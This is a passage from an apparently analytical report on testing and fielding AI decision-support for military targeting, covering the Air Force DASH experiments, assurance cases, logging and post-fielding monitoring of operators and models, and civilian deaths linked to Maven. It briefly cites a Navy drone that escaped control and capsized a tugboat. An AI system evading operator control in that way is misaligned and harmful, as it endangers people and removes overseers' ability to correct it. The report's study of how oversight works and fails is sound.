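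In all of these designs, operators should learn their results only after the last session, unless the real system would give them feedback. Feedback would make them better at the task and reveal how common the errors are.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a useful public example because it involved trained operators and, at least in its first run, compared people with and without software. Three two-week events took place in 2025. In each, companies and a military coding team built planning tools and tested them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

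The first DASH sprint dealt with which actions were possible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, such as attacking or rescuing it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official article, describes how American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools, then similar ones with them. The Air Force's claim of a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people comes from this sprint. The number of valid solutions also tripled.

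These results are encouraging, but every crew worked without the tools first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Operators also helped the developers improve the tools during the event, which was sensible for building software but means they were not ordinary users. The error comparison was between machine and human answers, so it does not show how many machine errors the battle managers caught.

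Accounts of the second experiment conflict. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) relies on Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, while Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* gives the official version.

| | Claude's account | Official account |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Plan strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons | Choose the best weapon for each target |
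| Speed | 10 software plans in about 8 seconds, 3 human plans in about 16 minutes | Recommendations in under 10 seconds |
| Number of options | About 400 times as many per minute | 30 times as many as people alone |
| Quality | Some software plans would not work | Accuracy on par with people |

The two statements about quality could both be true if many of the human plans would not have worked either, but Claude gave no error rate for people or software. The difference in how the two accounts describe the task is harder to explain. The official article says that generating full courses of action was the subject of the next experiment, which suggests that Claude described the task imprecisely, but neither account contains enough detail to settle this.

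Claude described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A planner can easily overlook such an error, particularly in a long list. According to Henley, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Nobody could check that many, so people would look only at the few the software ranked highest. The quality of those few therefore matters much more than the average quality of all the solutions.

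*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, the best tool's plans were 97% "viable" and "tactically valid", compared with 48% for plans by American, Canadian and British operators. The operators took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

That comparison favoured the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but some problems involved space, cyber or naval forces, and one junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, and people forgot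 parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them, which a headquarters may not have time to do in a real crisis.

The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, so luck may have raised it. Suppose seven tools each produced 30 plans and each had a true rate of 85%. The best of them would score about 93% on average by chance. The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind its figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much luck contributed. A new test of the winning tool would show this.

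The published results omit the figure that matters most for assessing human-machine teaming, which is how well operators and the tool performed together. The team did better than the software if operators rejected the 3% of plans that were unusable, but it may have done worse if they also replaced good plans with worse ones. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that working with them increased her trust. Her account suggests she treated them as drafts, but it does not show whether she found the faults in them.

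The experiments continued in May 2026, when the Air Force connected three types of tool, so that one suggested actions, the next matched weapons to them and the last built full plans. Chaining tools creates a new risk, because each may use the previous one's output without checking it. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only 73% of cases. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a battle manager who said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software it could complete five or six in that time. Analysis of the data was still under way.

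*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes the operators as expert evaluators who looked for weaknesses while developers sat behind them. The number and quality of the plans rose in the second week, but by then the developers had changed the tools and the operators had practised. Working this way is good for improving software, but a trial to decide whether to field it needs a fixed version and no developers in the room.

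Another DASH followed in July 2026, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that the organisers collected data on workload but gives no error rates. The organisers of a future DASH could fairly easily add seeded errors, such as plans that use the wrong sensor for the weather, and count how many the battle managers reject. The simulation would have to include weather, though, and in the third experiment staff added its effects by hand.

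### Raising the difficulty

A trial at two levels of workload cannot show how a team will perform at a third. Joint activity testing, developed at Ohio State University, addresses this by measuring how a human-machine team's performance changes as its task gets harder. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed it to help evaluators anticipate how a team will respond to untested scenarios. They have used it in healthcare and intelligence analysis.

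An evaluator might apply the idea to the farmland detector by raising the number of marks an hour until the team can no longer cope. These invented results, which give the share of correct decisions, compare teams using two versions of the software:

| Marks an hour | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 97% |
| 40 | 87% | 96% |
| 60 | 83% | 93% |
| 80 | 78% | 60% |

A trial that stopped at 60 marks would favour version B. At 80, teams with version A are still doing fairly well, but the performance of teams with version B has collapsed, perhaps because its display hides older marks when the list fills up. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls such a collapse brittleness and criticises tests of separate components for failing to predict it.

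A commander who expects no more than 40 marks an hour might still reasonably choose version B, as long as someone limits the queue. The results would also help set that limit.

The example also shows that extrapolation can fail. A curve drawn through version B's first three results would predict about 88% to 90% at 80 marks, which is badly wrong. Evaluators therefore need to test well beyond the workload they expect in service, and cannot rely on a smooth curve to predict where the team will fail. They also have to decide what "harder" means. Snow, jamming and a longer queue are different kinds of difficulty, and a team that copes with one may fail at another. If each session is harder than the last, tiredness and practice will affect the results, so some teams should meet the levels in a different order.

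Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing* reports that researchers at the university had applied the method in four domains by October 2021. That shows the method is practical, but not that its predictions about untested scenarios are accurate. A good check would be to predict a team's performance at a new level of difficulty, then test the team at that level and compare the result with the prediction.

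### Why simulated operators cannot yet replace people

Recruiting trained analysts is slow and expensive, so trial designers may want to replace them with a computer program that accepts or rejects the model's outputs. A program could work through a million marks overnight, which would solve the problems of small samples and rare errors.

Someone has to decide how the simulated operator behaves, and in the minefield simulation the researchers wrote those rules themselves. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* does better by fitting its simulated nurses to data from three randomised experiments with 3,502 people in total. But those experiments supply only nine data points on how reliance changes with an AI's accuracy. The simulation also leaves out time pressure, teamwork, accountability and stress, and its developers warn against applying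 its reliance formula outside the range of accuracy they studied. A strike cell would involve all four factors, and its model would often be more accurate than any in that range.

Running such a simulation a million times shows very precisely what its rules imply, but not whether analysts follow them. A language model playing an analyst has a similar problem, even if its answers sound convincing, because nobody knows whether it misses the same farm trucks as a tired analyst. Finding out requires comparing it with real analysts on the same seeded errors, which means running the human trial anyway.

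Before that trial, simulated operators can still show whether the software records every decision correctly, whether a scenario is impossible to finish in the time allowed, and how many real operators the evaluators will need under different assumptions about how much operators vary. After several human trials of similar systems, evaluators could test whether a simulation predicts the results of the next one. If it does so repeatedly, including when errors are rare and the queue is long, it might replace some human sessions after a minor software update.

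## Deciding whether to field the system and under what conditions

After a trial, somebody has to decide whether the measured errors are acceptable. In the farmland example, analysts using the model approved strikes on almost two extra civilian vehicles for each extra military one, which is a strong reason not to use the detector in its current form for strike approvals.

Restricting how the software is used might change the result. Suppose the evaluators repeat the trial, but the software shows marks only on open roads, and analysts search the farms themselves and must check a newer image before confirming a mark. The last row gives invented results for this version, again with 100 military vehicles in the area.

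| | Military vehicles approved | Civilian vehicles approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice, no model | 70 | 20 | 22% |
| Model without restrictions | 86 | 50 | 37% |
| Model with restrictions | 80 | 15 | 16% |

### Comparing the system with present practice

Waiting for a system that never makes mistakes would leave the strike cell with its current methods, which also put civilians at risk. With the restrictions, the detector does better than those methods on both counts.

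The improvement could still be due to chance. If the approvals are independent, a count of 15 is compatible with a long-run average of about 8 to 25, and a count of 20 with 12 to 31. At the same rates, the trial would need about six times as many vehicles to show a clear difference. The comparison also assumes that the number of vehicles reviewed stays the same. A cell that reviewed three times as many would wrongly approve about 45 civilian ones.

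Present practice may already be unacceptable. A fall in wrong approvals from 22% to 16% is an improvement, but no commander should order strikes at either rate. A commander might sensibly use the detector's marks to decide where to send a second drone or a patrol for a closer look, and base any strike on what they find. The assessor should also ask whether a better camera or another analyst would achieve more for the same money.

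### A short assurance case

An assurance case sets out the reasons for trusting a system in a form that others can challenge. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim is true. They work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that advise the government. In their framework, the main claim to be supported for any system is that it will do what its users intend, within its defined scope and without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service.

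For the farmland detector, the claim might be that from May to September, strike cells that use it on the valley's open roads to decide where to look again will find more military vehicles and approve fewer civilian ones as targets than they do now. Several smaller claims support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises military vehicles on these roads | A local test on flights kept out of training | Nobody tested it in fog |
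| Analysts catch most of its wrong marks | They caught 80% of 300 seeded errors (95% interval 73% to 87%) | Errors will be much rarer in service |
| Commanders notice old images | They refused 18 of 20 strikes based on old images | Only five commanders took part |
| Cells do better than at present | 80 military and 15 civilian approvals, against 70 and 20 | Too few vehicles to rule out chance, and no trial of the second look |
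| Cells can work without the model | One four-hour drill in daylight | No drill at night |

The general in charge has to address each gap, and can do so by forbidding use in fog, paying for a larger trial, or accepting that the catch rate in service may be well below 80%. Kapusta and colleagues do not consider a system assured until the relevant people have accepted the case for it, but they let each organisation decide who those people are and how much risk is too much.

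The person who accepts the risk should be able to reduce it. An analyst cannot add staff or move a deadline, and a programme manager may be under pressure to deliver on time. The general can change the staffing, the deadline and the rules of use, so the general should sign a statement of the risk, with numbers. If the detector directly supported strikes, the statement would have to say, "Of every 95 vehicles these cells approve, I expect about 15 to be civilian." A general who would not sign that should not sign a vaguer version. Kapusta and colleagues want the case to also give confidence to people subjected to the system, but the valley's farmers will not be at the meeting, so a lawyer and a specialist in civilian harm should be able to put objections in the file.

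People can also end up using an assurance case to defend a decision they have already made. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Someone outside the project should try to find flaws in the argument before the general reads it.

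A good score on one fielding criterion should not make up for a bad score on another. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose minimum standards for test evidence, oversight, data, operator readiness and whether the system stays within its commanders' intent. Under that scheme, a very accurate detector would still fail if nobody had trained the analysts who use it. They also point out that a 5% error rate may be tolerable in a system that only makes recommendations and intolerable in one that controls a lethal weapon. The higher tolerance for recommendations depends on how carefully people review them, since an analyst who approves every one adds little protection.

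### Conditions of use

The permission should list what operators may do, so that any use nobody thought of is not allowed. For the detector, it might cover finding military vehicles on the valley's open roads from May to September, with a slanting camera and the version of the model that the evaluators tested. Use in a town or after a software update would need a new decision. The software can enforce part of this by hiding marks outside the permitted area.

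One condition for fielding the system is a ceiling on how many of its marks an analyst reviews each hour. If the required checks take three minutes per mark, an analyst who never pauses can review 20 an hour, so a realistic ceiling might be 15. The rule must also cover any marks above the ceiling. Staff could bring in more analysts or search a smaller area, but if they leave marks unread, the commander's map should show the roads where those marks fall as unsearched.

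The minimum checks can include those drawn from the hazard analysis, such as looking for farm equipment, and a check against one source that does not depend on the detector. The commander should then receive the image and the time it was taken, along with the word "confirmed". Software can block approval until someone opens the newer image, but it cannot make that person look carefully. The Mars-landing experiment gave little reason to rely on a checklist alone.

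Operators should earn a certificate by reviewing the system's outputs, since attending a course does not show that they can find errors. The test must include correct outputs too, or an operator could pass by rejecting everything. Short tests are unreliable. If the pass mark is 16 of 20 planted errors, an operator who catches 60% of errors in the long run will pass about 5% of the time, but one who catches 80% will fail about 37% of the time. A longer test or a second attempt with new images would reduce the number of good operators who fail. The certificate should lapse when the model changes enough to make different mistakes.

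A unit also needs a fallback for when the model or its data link fails. Returning to raw video works only if the unit still has enough people who can search it, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that this skill will fade if analysts rely on the model. The unit will search fewer roads this way, so the commander has to expect fewer targets that day. Any analyst should be able to suspend the marks when something looks wrong, without first proving what it is.

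The pressure to waive these conditions will be greatest on the first night of a war, when a commander wants a thousand targets by morning. Because a limit isn't binding if any duty officer can lift it, the permission to field the system should specify who can waive each condition, for how long, and who must be told.

### Training operators as handlers

Most certification schemes introduce operators to a finished model. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes bringing them in earlier, as armies do with dog handlers. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasoning but learns from long experience when the dog is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than a technical explanation of how the system works.

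Under this approach, future operators would see the training data, watch the model make mistakes, learn how developers correct them, and try to trick it. An analyst who spent an afternoon fooling the detector with irrigation pipes is likely to remember this weakness better than one who read about it in a manual. Wood also argues that the word "handler" makes responsibility clearer, because people already expect a dog's handler to judge when it is safe to let the dog off the leash.

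The comparison has limits, several of which Wood acknowledges. A dog's mistake usually affects one place, while networked copies of a model can make the same mistake across many drones. Attachment can also be dangerous. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, although such robots are meant to spare soldiers that kind of risk.

Unlike a dog, a model can change overnight when developers retrain it, and an operator's feel for the old version may then be misleading. Analysts who work with a model for a long time could also learn to repeat its errors, as happened in the experiment on inherited bias. Maven has 100,000 users, too many for developers to involve in its training. A few handlers in each unit could help train the model and then teach everyone else, but evaluators would have to leave those handlers out of trials.

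Wood offers an untested sketch. A fair test would have some analysts spend a day trying to break the model and others spend a day in ordinary instruction, then compare how often each group catches new errors and how often it wrongly overrides the model.

### What American and British rules require

International law leaves much of this decision to commanders. Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where armed forces may use AI in the steps leading to a strike.

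The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" by review time, sources or error rates, and American officials have defended the word as deliberately flexible. This flexibility is useful because a crew facing an incoming missile cannot review it as thoroughly as a planner can review a building. But it also lets two assessors disagree about whether the same 20-second check is appropriate.

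The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it may not apply to a decision-support system such as the detector, even though a mistake by the detector could lead to a driver being killed.

The policy may also be changing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. That period ended by late September, so an assessor should check which version is in force. The article also says that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

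Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy treats the risks of moving too slowly as greater than those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, so a test that only a policy requires is easier to skip than one that Congress requires.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. The act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing AI models. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, July 2026) describes senators' steps to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI but finds important gaps in the protection of civilians.

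Britain's rules apply more directly to the farmland detector. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers autonomous machines and also software that recognises objects or supports decisions. It bases policy on "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners prefer to the American one. But people are to exercise that control through "context-appropriate human involvement", so British assessors also have to decide what is appropriate.

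The directive marks compulsory actions with "must" and recommended ones with "should". Confidence in a system must match how heavily people rely on it, and the people who own the risk must judge the evidence throughout the system's life. There is no scale for measuring confidence or reliance. The UK Ministry of Defence also recommends weighing the risks of AI against those of existing technology and, where AI advises an operator, identifying the operator's other sources. Identifying those sources is a good test of the AI's influence, because if an analyst's only evidence is the mark on the screen, the software has in effect made the decision.

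The cover note calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the tools it depends on were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026. An assessor should ask a British project team which requirements it has met and which it still plans to meet.

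### Fewer independent testers

In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational tests put a system in the hands of its intended users under realistic conditions, so they are the natural place to measure a catch rate. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these tests for major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

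In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, a cut of about half. His memorandum cited an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The smaller office has fewer independent people to question a weak trial plan or a flattering report, though the number of tests need not fall by half because the armed services run most of them. Trials of human-machine teams need a lot of this scrutiny because a careless choice of operators or seeded errors can make a bad system look good. Nobody has published a measurement of how the cuts have affected AI systems.

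The organisations that want the equipment could also gain more control over testing it. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate committee's version of the 2027 authorisation bill, which would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and give that command its own authority over operational tests. The provision may not be in the final act. If it is, the command's testers will know the equipment well, but their commander will also be responsible for getting it into service.

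### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argues that the process is too slow for modern war. When he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). In November he issued a corrected memo to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). While a useful weapon awaits approval, soldiers under drone attack must do without it.

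Delay can also lead to civilian deaths. If the restricted detector does cut wrong approvals from 20 to 15, the cell keeps using the worse method during each extra month of testing.

Nobody knows before the trial how the detector will affect wrong approvals. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it would reduce them by five a month, and a 20% chance that it would add 30, as the unrestricted version did. Fielding it untested would then add two wrong approvals a month on average (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5), even though it would probably reduce them. Considering only wrong approvals, a month of testing is worthwhile if the chance of the bad outcome is above about 14%. A commander would also have to consider the launchers that the detector might find in that month, which could justify fielding it untested at a higher risk when friendly troops are under fire.

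Critics think the Pentagon has accepted too much of that risk. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the current approach was to "sprint as fast as we can with scissors". In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues that faster systems leave people less chance to notice and correct errors, and cites a US Navy test in which a drone escaped control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. Operators and civilians, who usually don't set the timetable for fielding a system, bear most of the consequences when operators' reliance on it has not been tested.

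Much of this argument conflates how quickly a ministry fields a system with how quickly an operator must decide on each target. A ministry can cut months of paperwork without giving the operator any less time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, was talking about decisions when he praised AI for helping leaders make them "faster than the enemy can react", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). That speed is valuable against a launcher about to fire, but much less so against a building that has stood in the same place for years, because an extra hour of checking would rarely let the target escape.

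War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* accepts that current oversight methods cannot keep up with AI-assisted targeting and concludes that governments should redesign them. It urges allies to agree now on which judgements must stay with people. Software could check the age of every image the detector uses in seconds, so that the analyst can spend the full three minutes examining the truck. Fielding the detector in stages also helps, because units can use its marks to direct cameras while evaluators finish the trial for strikes.

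### The approval button and the operator's responsibility

Hegseth responds to concerns about control by saying that "humans make decisions". Witnesses before a congressional commission challenged this kind of assurance on 16 September 2026. According to Oliverio, they argued that an approval button does not prove that anyone is in control, because the person pressing it may lack the time or information to disagree.

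The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing did not test the argument against a serving commander's account of how reviews work. The argument doesn't depend on who made it, though, because if an analyst has 20 seconds and no access to the patrol log, a click does not show that the analyst reviewed anything.

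If the analyst confirms the farm truck under those conditions and the driver dies, an investigator may stop at the analyst, whose name is on the approval. The supplier can blame the analyst, and the commander can say the target was "confirmed". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the analyst's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The Army board that recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director faced a similar question about how much one person could have done.

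It would also be wrong to excuse the analyst entirely. An analyst who had ten minutes, a clear image of sprinklers and the authority to refuse should answer for confirming them as a launcher. If the analyst lacked the time or the information, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the deadline, the staffing and the display. The Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'* reports that Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer, raised a related problem with autonomous weapons in evidence for an Irish parliamentary committee, arguing that it would be hard to hold operators or companies accountable "for the unpredictable actions of a machine they cannot understand". Wood's handlers would understand their system better, but calling someone a handler adds to their responsibility without giving them more time for the review.

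An assessor can check for this before fielding. For each person who can approve a strike, the file should show how long the required checks take, how much time the person will have, what evidence will be on the screen, and what happens if they refuse. If the checks take three minutes and the schedule allows 49 seconds, the general who signs the assurance case is accepting responsibility for approvals made without proper checks, and the file should include that general's name.

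After a strike, investigators need records to apply the same test. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March whether a human had verified the school in Minab as a target. A bare "yes" would have told them little. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Hehir reports that the department, when questioned about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Permission to field the detector should therefore require the software to log the model version, the images and reports on the analyst's screen, the time spent on each mark, and the name of anyone who waived a condition.

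## Monitoring operators and models after fielding

A trial tests one version of the software, used by one group of people in one place. All three start to change soon after approval, so the trial's results gradually stop describing the system in use.

### Why a passed trial expires

The area where a system is used can change without notice. For example, farmers may buy new machinery, or the enemy may notice that the detector looks for long tubes and start covering them.

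Developers also update the model, and even a more accurate version can lead to more uncaught errors. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and operators who know its habits catch 80% of those errors, so 10 get through. The new version gets 40 wrong, but 25 of them are of a kind the operators have never seen, and they catch just 30% of these. They still catch 80% of the other 15, so about 20 errors get through in total.

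Operators grow complacent partly because skipping a check usually does no harm. If a model is 95% accurate, an analyst who confirms ten marks without looking has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes (0.95¹⁰). An analyst who confirms a wrong mark may never find out, so after a few months analysts can come to believe that the checks are a waste of time.

The loss of skill that Bainbridge described is easier to measure. Once a month, analysts could search an hour of raw video without the model, and evaluators could compare their results with those from the trial, in which analysts working alone found 70 of 100 military vehicles. If the unit finds only 55 of 100 a year later, searching without the model, which is the fallback when the data link fails, works less well than the commander expects.

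Staff turnover can make the trial irrelevant even if nobody's skills decline. If a third of the analysts leave each year, fewer than half of those present for the trial will remain after two years. Their replacements may learn the job from colleagues who have already dropped some of the checks.

### Triggers for a new test

A yearly re-test would be simple to schedule but would miss a model update in the second month. It makes more sense to link each test to the change that makes it necessary. For the farmland detector, the list might be:

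| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version or threshold | The model on the same local flights, comparing which vehicles it gets wrong as well as how many |
| Errors of a new kind after an update | Operators, with those errors seeded |
| New area, season, sensor or enemy tactic | The model on local images, then operators if its errors have changed |
| New display, procedure or staffing level | The whole team, including a rehearsal with a false target |
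| Half of the trial's operators have left | The current operators |
| A poor result in the monthly drill | Operators without the model, after more practice |
| Too many uncaught errors in a random sample | The whole system, with that use suspended |
| A strike on civilians, or one that someone stopped just in time | The step that failed, with that use suspended |

The general should set the sample size and the suspension threshold before fielding the system, because people who have come to depend on it will find reasons to keep using it. Suppose a specialist checks 200 accepted outputs each week and the rule is to suspend the detector if five or more are wrong. If the true error rate among accepted outputs is 1%, the rule will cause a needless suspension in about 5% of weeks. If the rate rises to 4%, the rule will trigger a suspension in about 90% of weeks.

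Software companies use an "error budget", under which they stop releasing new versions when failures exceed an agreed level and resume only once they understand the problem. Hudson applies this idea to the Maven Smart System in an opinion piece for Foreign Policy in Focus, and finds no equally clear public rule that would slow the system after grave harm to civilians. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme while it was still investigating the Minab strike. The analogy is imperfect because an online service can count its failures within minutes, while a strike cell may not learn for months that it hit the wrong target.

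### What to log

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs at least five kinds of record. For the farm truck, they might look like this:

| Record | Entry for the farm truck | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version 3, threshold 0.8 | Had evaluators tested this version? |
| What the screen displayed | Red outline, "launcher", 0.91, forty marks waiting | What could the analyst have known? |
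| Time spent | 14 seconds | Was there time for the required checks? |
| Information opened | One still image, but neither the raw video nor the patrol report | Did the analyst look for evidence against the label? |
| Action taken | Analyst confirmed at 10:10, commander approved at 10:20 | Who decided what, and in what order? |

The software has to save the display as it appeared when the operator made the decision, because running the model again later may produce a different label and the target record may have changed. The software should also log the marks that people rejected. Otherwise, investigators will see the wrong marks that people accepted but not the correct ones they rejected. A full log can show that a window was open for three minutes, but not that anyone was looking at it. If commanders rank staff by these times, analysts will learn to leave windows open.

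The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, shows what happens without such records. He died in February 2024, when American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication AI had played any part, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85.

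Airwars read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that investigators had not examined the technology used in choosing targets. A log will not help if investigators never ask for it, so the assessment form also needs a question about software.

### Why the override rate misleads

Once a system logs every action, the easiest figure to report is the override rate, the share of outputs that operators reject or change. It is a very weak measure of how well operators are doing. If a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and operators override 50, the override rate is 5% whether they caught every error or none.

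| | They catch every error | They catch none |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 50 | 0 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 0 | 50 |
| Errors in the final result | 0 | 100 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

In the second case, the operators have doubled the number of errors. In the notation used earlier, where e is the model's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrongful override rate,

override rate = ec + (1 − e)w

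The log gives only the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of e, c and w fit it. A falling override rate could therefore mean that the model has improved or that the operators have stopped checking its output.

Independently checking a random sample of outputs distinguishes the two cases. A specialist identifies the vehicle in each of 100 outputs drawn at random from the 1,000, without seeing the model's label or the operator's verdict. The model will have mislabelled about five of the 100. The operators will have overridden all of these in the first case and none in the second. The check fails only if the sample contains no mislabelled outputs, the chance of which is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰).

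Real operators will fall in between, and five wrong outputs are too few to estimate a catch rate. Checking all 50 overrides and a random 200 of the 950 accepted outputs is more efficient. Suppose 31 of the overrides corrected errors, 19 replaced correct outputs with wrong ones, and four of the 200 accepted outputs were wrong. Four in 200 is 2%, which implies about 19 errors among all 950. The model therefore made about 50 errors, and operators caught 31 of them, a catch rate of 62%. They wrongly overrode 19 of about 950 correct outputs, or 2%.

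Four errors in one week's sample of 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 5%, so the catch rate could be between about 40% and 85%. After four similar weeks, the range narrows to about 50% to 74%.

The checker also makes mistakes. One who wrongly faults 1% of correct outputs would add about two false errors to the sample of 200, equal to half of the four in the example, so a second specialist should review every apparent error. Both specialists need better evidence than the analyst had, such as a later image or a visit by a patrol. If nobody can establish what a vehicle was, they should record the result as "unknown", because counting it as correct would overstate accuracy. They should also search a random sample of video in which the model marked nothing, since the log doesn't record the vehicles the model missed.

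### Barisha and the Maven study

Outsiders who want to know whether Maven has helped or harmed civilians have no such sample, so they have to work from reports of strikes and deaths. The journalist Namir Shabibi did this in a November 2026 investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) opens with a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was pointed at it. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was driving home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's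 right arm. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. People decided that it was a threat, and what they saw and how long they had are not publicly known. The detection would count as a success in a test of the model, but perhaps nobody would have attacked the car without it. A detector that finds more objects therefore also gives its operators more chances to misjudge one.

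The Airwars version of the investigation, *Maven's dawn*, relies on Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven arrived at an American special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. The figures below come from a summary, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
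|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 came from a higher toll per strike. But adjusting for the number of strikes may also remove part of the effect of AI, since one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets.

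The higher share of harmful strikes, about 31 of 153 (one in five) compared with about nine of 64 (one in seven), could be due to chance. If strikes are independent, the difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval from about −4 to +17.

Policy changed in the same period. The War Horse reports that President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017, which gave commanders more freedom to strike. Before that, they had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Mail & Guardian reports that attacks tripled "almost immediately". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the government also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used more contractors.

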